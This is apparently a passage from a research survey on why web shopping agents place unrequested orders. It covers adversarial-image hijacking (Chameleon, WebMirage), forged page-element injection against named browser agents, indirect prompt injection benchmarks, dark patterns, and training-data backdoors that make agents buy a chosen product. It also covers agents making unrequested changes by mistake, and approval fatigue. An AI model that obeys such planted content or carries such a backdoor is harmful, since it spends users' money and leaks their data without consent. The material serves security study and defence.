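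In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to web agents. They wrote 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena's shopping, forum and classified advert sites. The attacker was a legitimate user, such as a seller, who could alter one piece of text or one picture in their own post. The attacker could change each colour value in the picture by at most 16 levels out of 256, and the picture took up less than 5% of the screenshot the agent received.

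Their most successful image attack didn't target the main model directly. Some agents at the time used a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture in words for the main model. The attackers had a copy of the captioner, π. For a picture x and a chosen caption z, they looked for the small change δ that made the caption most likely:

max log π(z | x + δ), with every value in δ no larger than 16/256.

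An altered picture could also plant an instruction through its caption, which the main model received as text. The instruction could be, for example, to upvote the attacker's post before doing anything else. The attack succeeded in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V and 31% with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus.

Without a captioner to exploit, the attackers used freely available image models as stand-ins for GPT-4o's own vision, and their success rate fell to 10%. Planting text in the listing succeeded 40% of the time, more often than any image attack on GPT-4o.

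Some of the attackers' goals were unrequested actions, such as adding the attacker's item to the cart, upvoting a post, or leaving a positive comment when the user had asked for a negative one. Other goals were only to change what the agent believed about an item, such as its colour or price. The 67% covers both kinds, so it isn't a rate of unwanted cart additions or comments. Each test also began on the page with the altered content, so that the agent was sure to see it. All the models are now more than two years old, and the result matters mainly as the first clear demonstration that one seller's picture could redirect an agent.

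#### From a fixed page to a changing one

An image on a real shopping site rarely appears in the same place twice, because rankings change, adverts load and other products appear beside it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, found that two earlier attack methods mostly failed under these conditions, with average success rates between 3.9% and 11.1% depending on the method and model.

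Their own attack, Chameleon, trains the picture on thousands of simulated pages. GPT-4o turns the target site into an empty template, and a program fills it with random products or posts from the real site, placing the attacker's picture in varying positions. The attack then adjusts the picture to minimise

L = L_CE(a, â) + 0.3 × (mean attention outside the picture / mean attention on the picture).

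Here L_CE is small when the model's output a matches the attacker's chosen command â. Attention measures how heavily the model weighs each part of the screenshot, so the second term rewards a picture that draws attention away from the rest of the page.

The chosen command was to open an address, such as that of a promotional or phishing site. Averaged over six shopping, social media and music sites, Qwen2-VL-7B produced exactly that command in 16.6% of tests, UI-TARS-7B-DPO in 26.2%, OS-Atlas-Base-7B in 32.6% and LLaVA-1.5-13B in 50.1%. These are small open models, and the attacker had full access to each. A picture made for one model sometimes worked on its close relatives, but no picture made for another model worked on LLaVA, or the reverse.

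The percentages measure what the models wrote when given a screenshot and no browser. Zhang and colleagues also ran one demonstration with a working browser and a local copy of a music site. The user had asked the agent to open the first recommended playlist. The agent did so when the page showed the original picture, but went straight to the promotional site when the picture was altered.

Chameleon uses a picture to make an agent open a promotional site. The agent uses the same command to open a cart link, so a picture could in principle also make it open a shop address that adds unrequested items to the cart. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

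#### From a chosen listing to a finished purchase

Making an agent click a particular listing is harder than making it open a web address, which stays the same on every page. The agent's program relabels the clickable elements each time, so the attacker's listing might be number 3 on one visit and number 7 on the next. The attacker can't change the picture after uploading it, so the same picture has to make the model choose whichever number the listing has.

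Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, solved this with an attack called WebMirage. Like Chameleon, it trains the picture on many rearranged pages, but it also works out the listing's correct label on each one. It then analyses the agent's code to find which words of the model's answer the program uses. Models often write a paragraph of reasoning before naming an element to click, and the program discards the reasoning. Training the picture only on the part that leads to the click raised WebMirage's average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

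Han and colleagues tested four agent set-ups on 2,250 tasks. Two of them, SeeAct and WebVoyager, worked on 13 public websites, each with five open models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Phi-3-Vision-4B, MiniCPM-o-8B, LLaVA-v1.5-13B and LLaVA-v1.6-34B. The other two used CogVLM on VisualWebArena's shop. The researchers replaced a picture in their own browser and uploaded nothing to the sites, so that real customers would not see the replacement.

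The agents clicked the attacker's listing in 85.4% to 96.2% of tests, depending on the set-up. In every task, the same agent had chosen a different listing when the picture was unaltered. These figures come from page arrangements used to train the attack. On new arrangements, the success rate was 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points lower.

For comparison, Han and colleagues adapted the Chameleon attack to make the agent click a fixed label, and it succeeded in 16.6% to 18.4% of tests. This result is weak evidence of how well the original attack opens an address, because the adaptation gave Chameleon a target whose meaning changes from page to page and allowed only half as large a change to each pixel.

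Han and colleagues then ran SeeAct from the initial request to the end of the task. The agent chose the attacker's listing in 90.0% of tests and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. Most failed runs hit a page-loading error, a pop-up or a login, and only 9.4% of failures happened because the agent lost track of the task.

In these tests, though, the user had asked for a purchase or booking, and WebMirage redirected the request to another seller whose listing competed with others that could also satisfy it. When the attacker's picture was visible but unrelated to the request, the agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. An agent asked to summarise fax machine reviews would therefore probably not buy anything because of such a picture. The redirected purchase is unrequested if the user named a particular product or asked for the cheapest, but it is closer to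 unfair advertising if the user left the choice open and the listing fits.

The attacker also needs the agent's code and a copy of its model. Pictures made for one model worked on closely related models in 81.2% to 93.5% of tests, but on unrelated models in only 4.5% to 23.8%. The results are therefore most worrying for agents built on open models. Commercial agents such as Dots and Claude in Chrome use models that outsiders can't copy, and Han and colleagues didn't test any of these agents.

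### Forged page elements

Agent data injection plants text that imitates the information the agent's program supplies about the page. The text contains no instructions. Choi and colleagues, who introduced the attack, describe how it can make an agent that was asked to summarize reviews place an order.

On a product page, the "Buy Now" button might be element 3 in the numbered list that the model receives. The agent's program keeps a separate record of which number belongs to which button. The attacker's review contains a line in the same format as the list, describing a "Read More" button also numbered 3. No such button exists, and the shop stores the line as ordinary review text, but the model mistakes it for a real entry in the list.

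The user has asked for a summary of the reviews, so the model returns a command to click element 3, which is meant to show more of them. The program looks up 3 in its own record, where it refers to the "Buy Now" button, and clicks that button.

If the shop has one-click ordering, such as Magento's Instant Purchase, that click could place the order. If "Buy Now" opens a checkout instead, the agent would reach a page it didn't expect and might turn back. Choi and colleagues describe the result as an unintended purchase, which assumes that the shop has one-click ordering or that the agent continues through the checkout.

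The attacker has to know the list's format and the button's number. The format is easy to learn, because anyone can read the code of an open-source agent or run a closed one and inspect what it sends. The number was predictable in the agents that proved vulnerable, because their programs numbered the elements in order from the top of the page. Anything that changes how many elements are above the button, such as an extra banner for logged-in customers, could make the attacker's guess wrong.

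Choi and colleagues confirmed the weakness in three working agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Antigravity also referred to elements by screen coordinates, so an attacker could forge coordinates to make it click a chosen position. Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the paper appeared.

Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation before clicking, but the prompt stated only that the agent intended to click an element, not which one or why. A user who expects the agent to page through reviews would see the same message for "Next Page" as for "Buy Now". An explanation from the model wouldn't necessarily help, because the model has mistaken the element for "Read More". In related tests on coding agents, the reasoning shown to users repeated the forged information and made a harmful action look safe.

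ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it labelled elements with random strings instead of consecutive numbers. The attacker has to write the review before the agent visits the page, so they can't know which string the "Buy Now" button will have. Anti-forgery tokens protect forms in a similar way. But random labels don't help against planted instructions, and Atlas was among the browsers in Zenity's PleaseFix demonstrations.

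Choi and colleagues tested how readily six models accept forged data. They gave the models artificial page lists in Nanobrowser's format, without a browser, and counted an attack as successful when the model's answer contained the attacker's data. They ran similar tests on JSON, a common format for structured data, in which an attacker might forge the sender of an email. The GPT and Claude versions they tested date from August to December 2025.

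| Model | Success on page lists | Success on JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The success rates on page lists measure how often a model confuses a forged entry with a real one. They don't measure how often Claude in Chrome or Nanobrowser would buy something on a visit, because a live agent may never open the planted review or may have no reason to click the forged button. With random labels, success on page lists fell to zero for every model when the attacker lacked the right string, but rose to between 60% and 100% when the attacker had it. The protection therefore depends entirely on the attacker being unable to guess the string.

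The forged entry doesn't have to match the format exactly. When the attacker wrote the number in curly brackets instead of square ones, GPT-5.2 still accepted it in 53.3% of tests. Ordinary software would reject such a line, but a language model processes the list as text and infers its probable meaning.

Only 0.2% of AgentDojo's planted instructions succeeded against the same GPT-5.2, but when Choi and colleagues added 108 forged-data attacks to that benchmark, 49.1% of them succeeded. Developers have trained models to distrust commands in web content, but that training doesn't cover false statements about which button is which. An agent that clicks "Buy Now" because of such a statement is still trying to do what the user asked.

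### Diverting an agent and completing the attacker's goal

Planted text can distract an agent without getting the attacker what they want, so Evtimov and colleagues scored each of their 84 tests in two ways. They used GPT-4o to judge from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the text had diverted it. They also checked the final state of the site, such as whether the account's email address had changed, to see if the attacker had achieved their goal.

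An agent using o1 strayed from the user's task in 85.7% of tests but completed the attacker's goal in only 16.7%. OpenAI had trained o1 to give text from web pages less authority than the user's instructions. Agents using the other models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) completed the attacker's goal in at most 6% of tests.

In a typical failure, the user asked the agent to comment on an issue. The agent opened the profile settings, as the planted text instructed, but then lost track of the attacker's task. It returned to the user's request but could no longer find the right issue, so it completed neither task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The same agents completed only 2% to 21% of the ordinary GitLab and forum tasks in WebArena.

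Evtimov and colleagues suggest that completion rates were low because most realistic goals take several steps. If so, an attacker could do much better by choosing a goal that needs only one request, such as opening a cart link. The argument is easier to assess if the success rate is split in two:

P(goal) = P(diverted) × P(goal | diverted).

For o1, the second factor was 16.7 / 85.7, or about 19%. If the agent's first wrong action were enough to achieve the attacker's goal, this factor would be close to 100%, and the attack would succeed about as often as it diverted the agent.

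WASP offers some support for this. The planted text usually sent the agent to another address, and agents often went there but then failed to finish the attacker's task. If opening the address had itself filled a cart, the attack would have been complete at that point. The links with an instruction after the # sign diverted o1 more often than plain text did, but led to the attacker's goal less often, in 9.5% of tests against 23.8%. With a cart link, the attack might have succeeded about as often as it diverted the agent.

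A single request can make only some of the changes an attacker might want. It could cast a vote or place a one-click order. It could also add an item to a cart, but that doesn't complete the purchase. A forum post or an ordinary order takes several steps.

An attack with a short goal can also fail at the first step. Chameleon's target was a single command, and the four models produced it in only 16.6% to 50.1% of tests. The picture often failed to change the model's output, so the number of steps made no difference.

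Longer goals sometimes succeed. With WebMirage, the second factor was 86.9 / 90.0, or about 97%, even though the agent still had to complete a purchase or booking after choosing the attacker's listing. The user had asked for a purchase, so the remaining steps were part of the user's task. In WASP, by contrast, the agent had to remember a goal that conflicted with the user's. The length of the attacker's goal may therefore matter less than whether it fits the user's task.

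More capable agents may also have closed much of the gap already. Hossen's agents followed the planted link and approved the access request every time. Those tests used newer models and a note that fitted the user's task, and either factor could explain why the results differ from WASP's. Either way, an agent's limited skill no longer seems to offer much protection against an attack that takes two or three steps.

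None of these experiments isolates the effect of needing only one request. WASP's goals vary in length, from downvoting a post to creating an access token and sending it to the attacker. But they also vary in how harmful they look and how plausibly they fit the user's task, and either could affect whether a model pursues them. A proper test would keep the agent, the page and the wording of the planted text the same, and vary only whether the agent adds the same product through a cart link or through the "Add to Cart" button on its product page. A third condition that continued through the checkout would measure how many of the extra items become orders.

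## Misleading shop pages, tampered models and agent errors

An agent can make an unrequested purchase because the shop designed its pages to sell extras, because someone tampered with the model's training, or because the agent made a mistake. This can happen without anyone planting an instruction, an altered picture or a forged button.

### Misleading shop design

A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they didn't intend, such as a preselected warranty. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review in which the US Federal Trade Commission and its counterparts abroad found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined. Shops build these designs for people, but web agents read the same pages and click the same buttons.

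*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, by Shi, Fang and Chen, introduces WebDecept, a tool that adds misleading designs to VisualWebArena's shop while an agent is using it. Four of the tool's seven patterns are messages: a pop-up that offers 90% off to anyone who clicks, a banner across the top of the page, and a version of each with text that a language model writes to suit the user's task.

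The other three patterns are harder to see. Redirection changes the link behind the button the agent needs next, sending the agent to another page or site. The new link shows up in the accessibility tree but not in a screenshot. The cart add-on puts an item in the cart without any action by the agent. With the default 20% donation, someone buying a $50 kettle would also give $10. Price drift raises the total at checkout, by default to 1.2 times the original price, with no extra item to explain the difference. The $50 kettle would cost $60.

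The researchers ran 45 shopping tasks with each pattern. Every task involved a purchase. They measured

violation rate = runs with an unsafe action / runs that reached the pattern.

Clicking a pop-up, a banner or an altered link counted as unsafe, and so did continuing to checkout with the donation in the cart or an inflated total.

Each agent did the tasks under two sets of instructions. One only warned that the websites might not be trustworthy. The other gave detailed rules: treat pop-ups and banners as unreliable, avoid links that may lead off the site, and check before paying that the cart contains only what the user requested. The agent also had to check that

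total = items + delivery + taxes − discounts,

and stop if the total looked wrong. The table gives the violation rates in per cent, first with the warning and then with the rules.

| Pattern | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 53 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 41 | 58 → 21 | 100 → 34 |
| Banner | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
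| Personalised pop-up | 83 → 6 | 2 → 0 | 100 → 89 | 84 → 26 | 100 → 49 |
| Personalised banner | 34 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 7 | 47 → 4 | 21 → 0 |
| Redirection | 100 → 84 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Cart add-on | 100 → 14 | 100 → 11 | 100 → 27 | 100 → 19 | 100 → 26 |
| Price drift | 100 → 88 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 90 | 100 → 75 | 100 → 83 |

With only the warning, every model accepted the donation and the inflated total in every run that reached that point. The rules greatly reduced acceptance of the donation but had much less effect on the inflated total. An agent can spot an extra line in the cart by comparing it with the user's request, but it has to calculate the total itself to spot a wrong one, and a 20% surcharge could look like tax and delivery. GPT-5.1 missed the surcharge in every run at 1.2 times the price, but in far fewer runs at 1.5 and 2 times.

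The rules also stopped agents from finishing orders. GPT-5.1 completed 53% of the add-on tasks with the warning and only 9% with the rules, apparently because it usually stopped when it noticed the donation. In some runs it removed the donation and finished the order, which is probably what most users would want. Shi and colleagues consider this risky because an agent that undoes one change and continues may miss another that is less visible.

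The pop-up figures measure clicks, not purchases, because clicking a pop-up ended the run. The add-on and price figures aren't purchase rates either. WebDecept changes the page only in the agent's browser, not on the shop's server, so no order in these tests included a donation or a surcharge. The weaker models also often failed before the checkout. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed only 17% of the add-on tasks with the warning, or about 8 of 45, so its rates are probably based on few runs. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

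People fall for such designs too. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, gave people and agents the same tasks, including 90 with "sneaking" designs, which add costs or products without clear consent. These designs worked on people in 54.5% of attempts and on agents in 50% to 86%, depending on the agent. The gap was much wider for messages about what other customers were doing, which worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents 60% to 94%. The agents never produced the unwanted outcome on versions of the pages without the misleading design.

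Cuvin and colleagues also report that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible. That trend doesn't hold for every pair of models. Sneaking worked on GPT-5 in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 81.3% on the older GPT-4o.

Ersoy and colleagues built test sites with 14 dark patterns, including a shop that adds a warranty to the cart with every product. A single pattern worked on agents 41% of the time, averaged across all 14. The most effective prompts they tried gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular pattern, but these reduced susceptibility by only about 32%. A developer would also have to know about the pattern in advance to write them. WebDecept's rules also relied on such knowledge, because they named donations, memberships and warranties.

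### Adding an item and failing to remove one

An agent may add an extra item itself, or it may leave in the cart an item that the shop added. Ersoy and colleagues describe a pop-up with a small "x" that closes it and a large button that starts a free trial, which later charges the card on file. An agent that clicks the large button itself sends the request that starts the subscription. With WebDecept's donation, the shop adds the donation to the cart, and the agent only places the order the user asked for, which now includes a donation the user didn't request.

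The agent therefore takes no unrequested action until it places the order. If the user asked it only to fill the cart, the shop is responsible for the donation, and the agent failed by leaving it there without mentioning it. Placing the order commits the user to paying. Yang and colleagues' defence against misleading pages similarly treats keeping a preselected option or failing to opt out as a commitment that the user's task has to authorise.

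Asking the user to approve every click on "Add to Cart" would catch a warranty that the agent adds, but not one that the shop adds. Comparing the final cart with the user's request could catch both.

### Tampered models

Developers often fine-tune a general model for a particular job, which means training it further on examples of that job. For a shopping agent, each example records a user's request, the pages the agent saw and the actions it took. An attacker who can add examples can create what researchers call a backdoor by pairing a trigger, such as a certain product or type of request, with a purchase of the attacker's choice. The model learns from these examples to make that purchase when the trigger appears, and it shops normally the rest of the time.

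*BadAgent*, the 2024 work on agents that click a special button, also tested purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The trigger was a particular product, which the agent was trained to buy whenever it opened a page that listed it. When half the training examples were poisoned, three small models bought the product in 94% to 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. After further training on clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the attacker had to train the model and then persuade other people to use it, for instance by publishing it for download.

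In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer poisoned examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 200 ordinary WebShop examples and two poisoned ones. In each poisoned example, the user asks for sneakers, and the agent searches for a $690 leopard-print pair, opens its page and clicks "Buy Now". They wanted the agent to buy this pair whenever a user asked for sneakers, even size 10 running shoes under $80.

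The success rate depended heavily on which two examples the attacker used. The researchers had 200 candidates, which make 19,900 possible pairs. They first tried 750 random pairs, training a new copy of the model on each. The attack succeeded in 8.5% of tests on average, and at least half of the pairs never worked. The researchers then trained a smaller model on these results to predict which pairs would work, and used it to rank all 19,900. The best of the top-ranked pairs succeeded in 91% of 100 new sneaker requests, compared with 84% for the best random pair.

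The 91% figure may overstate how often the agent bought the $690 pair, because a test counted as a success if the pair's brand name appeared anywhere in the run. An agent that searched for the pair and then bought a different one would also count. The true purchase rate is probably not much lower, since the poisoned examples always go straight from the search to the purchase.

The attacker only has to get two examples into the training data and doesn't need access to the model's internals or control over how the developer trains it. Developers often train on public datasets, examples written by crowd workers and records of user sessions, and an outsider may be able to contribute to any of these.

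Finding a strong pair takes more resources. The 750 trials took about 25 minutes of training each, or more than 300 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At the rental prices Muhamed and colleagues assume, that would cost roughly $300 to $600. The trials also used the same starting model and the same 200 ordinary examples as the final test, and a real attacker might have to guess both. In related experiments with text responses, poisoned examples chosen for one model beat random ones on only some other models. Doubling the clean data stopped those attacks entirely under one training method, but they still succeeded up to 71% of the time under another.

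In both WebShop experiments, the user had asked the agent to buy something. Neither experiment demonstrated a backdoor that turns a request for a summary into an order, although nothing in the method seems to rule one out.

### Mistakes

Agents also change things by mistake, without any attacker or misleading design. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by auditing every state-changing request in 5,825 runs on three business platforms, used for IT support, software development and business records. The agent wrote commands that called the platform directly in about half of the runs and used a fixed set of named tools in the rest.

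Some tasks asked only for information, so any change was unrequested. Agents that wrote commands sent a state-changing request in 9 of 465 such tasks (1.9%), and agents with named tools did so in 2 of 466 (0.4%). In one task, the user wanted to see the access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one.

The audit also found that in 200 tasks that each asked for one new record, agents that wrote commands created a duplicate twice, while agents with named tools never did. Retries are a likely cause. The platforms refused 31% of the state-changing requests from the agents that wrote commands, and these agents often sent another request to the same address. If the first request succeeded, a retry can create a second record, which on a shop could be a second order.

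These rates don't apply to agents on shops and forums. Bechard and colleagues left web agents out of the audit because an agent's log doesn't show which clicks submitted a form. No comparable count for such agents appears to exist. The closest is Hossen's 92 runs with a harmless note, which produced no unwanted changes. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and it covers only the specific changes Hossen looked for. The rate also depends on the page, as Claude Haiku 4.5's approvals for the wrong account showed.

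A page can also change after an agent reads it but before it clicks, a problem that *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines. Suppose the user sets a $50 limit and the agent sees a price of $45. If the price rises to $60 before the click, the agent breaks the limit even though its decision was right for the page it read. A banner that loads late could also push a different button into the spot the agent is about to click. An attacker can cause such changes deliberately, but adverts and slow-loading parts of a page also cause them by accident.

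#### Tests that check only the requested result

Like WebArena's original scoring, many tests would miss these mistakes because they check only whether the agent made every required change, not whether it also made unrequested ones. In one of the duplicate cases, the agent created two records for the same problem and still passed because the test only required a matching record to exist. WebDecept's completion score has the same limitation, so Shi and colleagues report violations separately.

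*ProductWebBench* (2026) tests agents that edit website code. Of the runs that passed every completion check for a requested change, 28.2% failed an additional check. Completion checks can therefore miss a lot, but the figure may not apply to shopping, which is a different task.

Bechard and colleagues recommend tests that also require everything else to stay the same, and point to AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that already includes such checks. On a shop, a test could compare the cart, orders, saved addresses and subscriptions before and after each run. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that the same click can have different consequences depending on the login and the earlier session, so each run would have to start from a known state.

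### Telling the causes apart

Besides the agent's log, an investigator would need the shop's server records, which can show what the shop did on its own.

| Cause | Who gains | Likely trace | Evidence that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text, altered picture or forged button | Usually whoever posted it | The agent changes course after reading the content | The action stops when the same agent sees the page without the content |
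| Misleading design | The shop | An item appears in the cart without a click, or the agent clicks a prominent offer | The shop's own records, and the same extra in other customers' orders |
| Tampered model | Whoever profits from the chosen product | The agent heads for one product although nothing on the page favours it | A different model buys something else on the same pages, and the training data contains the pairing |
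| Mistake | Usually nobody by design, though the shop may keep the sale | A repeated request, a misread label or a page that changed before the click | No consistent beneficiary, and often a different result when the agent repeats the task |

Knowing who gained from a purchase is weak evidence of its cause on its own, because a shop also earns money when an agent orders something by mistake. Repeating the task is more informative if someone saved the pages as the agent saw them. To test for the sneaker backdoor, an investigator could ask the same agent to buy boots and then sneakers. If it kept to the budget for boots but repeatedly bought the $690 sneakers, the model would be the likely cause. The model's bias could still be accidental, and only the training data could show that someone introduced it deliberately.

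Misleading design and honest mistakes are the hardest to tell apart. Cuvin and colleagues define a dark pattern partly by the designer's intent to deceive, but the agent's log can't show intent, because a badly placed button leaves the same trace whether or not the shop meant to mislead. The shop's design documents or sales tests might settle the question, but the user is unlikely to have them and may have only the receipt. The shop holds the server records, and the agent's provider holds the log.

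## Why users do not notice

An unrequested order or post usually produces signs the user could see. The agent may ask for approval first, the browser may show each page as it loads, and the agent writes a report at the end. Afterwards, there may be an extra item in the cart, a receipt in the user's inbox, a charge on the card or a review on the shop's site. Users miss these signs mainly because they aren't looking when they appear, or because the signs look like part of the requested task.

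### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets the user stop a change before the agent makes it. It would reveal an unrequested purchase if it named the product, the price and the delivery address. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, note that OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email. But an agent that asks only at such moments can open a cart link without asking. Some prompts also don't identify the button the agent is about to click, as with Claude in Chrome.

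People also approve unrequested purchases that a prompt describes clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

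In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny every action. Of these people, 35% approved a $12 travel insurance policy that nobody had requested, 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass, and 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds per prompt.

These participants could see the purchases, so the results don't measure how often people overlook one. Some may have thought insurance was a sensible extra, and the money wasn't real. The results show that a prompt can record consent for a purchase the user never asked for and considered for only a few seconds.

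A confirmation prompt can also be accurate but leave out what makes the action harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem. A shopper could likewise miss a donation that the shop had added several pages earlier if the prompt gave the order total without mentioning it.

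Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional short prompt, and 24.2% when the prompt explained the combined effect of the request and the earlier steps. Missing information therefore seems to explain much of the failure, but not all of it. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so people may be less alert in everyday use, where most requests are harmless.

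#### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept permission prompts without reading them after seeing many. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic identify it as a core vulnerability of agents that ask for permission. Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

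Frequent approval is weak evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) attributes software practitioners' repeated approvals partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to finish work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval of every risky action can be less safe than asking less often, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

In Yan's study, users who saw fewer prompts did not make more careful decisions. The group that saw 18 prompts approved 40% of the unrequested actions. A second group saw only 10, because a model had allowed the other actions automatically, and approved 46%. Users in a third group set their own rules in advance and mostly chose to be asked each time. They saw about 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. But the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which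 is too short to show how months of prompts would affect users' decisions.

### The live view

Some agents let the user watch the browser as they work, so the user could catch an unrequested purchase by seeing the agent click "Add to Cart" or open the checkout. But the user has to be watching at that moment, and agents such as Dots can work between chats.

Tang and colleagues studied how well people supervise a web agent when they watch it work. Their 22 participants each completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator completing eight others. Each task used a mock website with one misleading design. Participants could pause a recording, or skip it to reject the agent's actions.

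The screen showed the agent's written plan beside the browser. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two checked only the tab it had opened, although other tabs contained alternatives.

Participants reported noticing no misleading designs in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Yet they avoided the unwanted outcome at least as often when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks. They tended to stop the agent when it did something unexpected, and Operator avoided many of the designs itself or paused to ask. Participants almost always checked the agent's actions when it asked them to confirm something, such as an order.

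In one task, the shop added an extra item to the cart. Of the participants who did this task alone, 70% noticed and corrected it, but that group had only about ten people. Everyone who supervised Operator avoided the extra item, but Operator had avoided it without help in an earlier test. The supervised result therefore doesn't show whether people would catch an agent that left the item in the cart.

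#### Tabs, redirects and addresses

A user who watches the live view closely can still miss a change. Suppose the agent is reading fax machine reviews and opens a cart link in a second tab. If the view stays on the first tab, the user sees only the reviews. If the view follows the agent, the user may see another page for a second or two before the agent closes it.

A redirect can hide the link that made the change. For example, after a WooCommerce custom link redirects the browser, the address bar shows only the final address. If the redirect leads to an ordinary product page, the user sees the agent looking at products, as they expected.

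The original address may not help much either. If it ends in `products=123:2`, users might guess that the link involves products, but few would know what product 123 is or that the 2 is a quantity. A shortened link hides even the product number. The cart page is much easier to understand, so users are more likely to notice the item if the redirect leads there.

### When the user's task still succeeds

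A user who gets what they asked for has little reason to look for anything else. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens in StakeBench, the set of attacks they ran on WebArena's shop. They applied 22 attack templates to each of 12 product categories, for a total of 264 cases. Thirteen templates used indirect prompt injection and nine used direct injection.

The tests covered two agent systems, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each case was run three times on each of the four combinations, for a total of 3,168 attacked runs. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and the task deviation rate is the share in which the attack materially disrupted the user's own task. The table gives the results for indirect injection.

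| Agent and model | Attack success | Task deviation |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% |

Some of the deviations would have happened without an attack. Wang and colleagues reran some of the cases on unaltered pages and found that the attacks raised the deviation rate by 16 to 27 percentage points. GPT-5 judged the runs, and its labels matched human reviewers' labels about 90% of the time for both measures. Both models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

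The two measures together give four possible outcomes for a run:

| | User's task intact | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails** | Robust behaviour | Misaligned disruption |
| **Attack succeeds** | Stealthy parasitism | Compounded failure |

In stealthy parasitism, the attack succeeds and the user's task still completes. For example, the agent might buy the product the user wanted but also post the user's address in a public review. Nothing about the order reveals the post. A disrupted task is more likely to make the user ask what went wrong.

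#### How many attacks left the task intact

Wang and colleagues report attack success and task deviation separately for attacks that harmed the user, but not how often both happened in the same run. The two rates still set a minimum for stealthy parasitism. On NanoBrowser, these attacks succeeded in 49.54% of runs, and the user's task was disrupted in 18.52%. Even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack, the remaining successes must have left the task intact:

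P(success and task intact) ≥ 49.54% − 18.52% = 31.02%.

The attack succeeded in 214 of the 432 runs, and the task was disrupted in 80, so at least 134 runs had a successful attack with the task intact. Those 134 runs are 31.02% of all runs and about 63% of the successful attacks. The same calculation for BrowserUse gives at least 31.71% of runs.

The true share is higher on NanoBrowser. Wang and colleagues also give the rates for each template and model. Some templates disrupted many tasks but rarely achieved the attacker's goal, so those disruptions can't all have happened during successful attacks. Subtracting separately for each template and model, then adding the results, gives at least 170 of the 432 runs, or 79% of the successful attacks.

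A task the judge counts as intact may not look normal to the user. In one purchase template, the user had allowed the agent to buy an alternative if the reviews recommended one, so the judge counted the task as intact when the agent bought the attacker's product. But the confirmation would name a different product from the one the user first requested.

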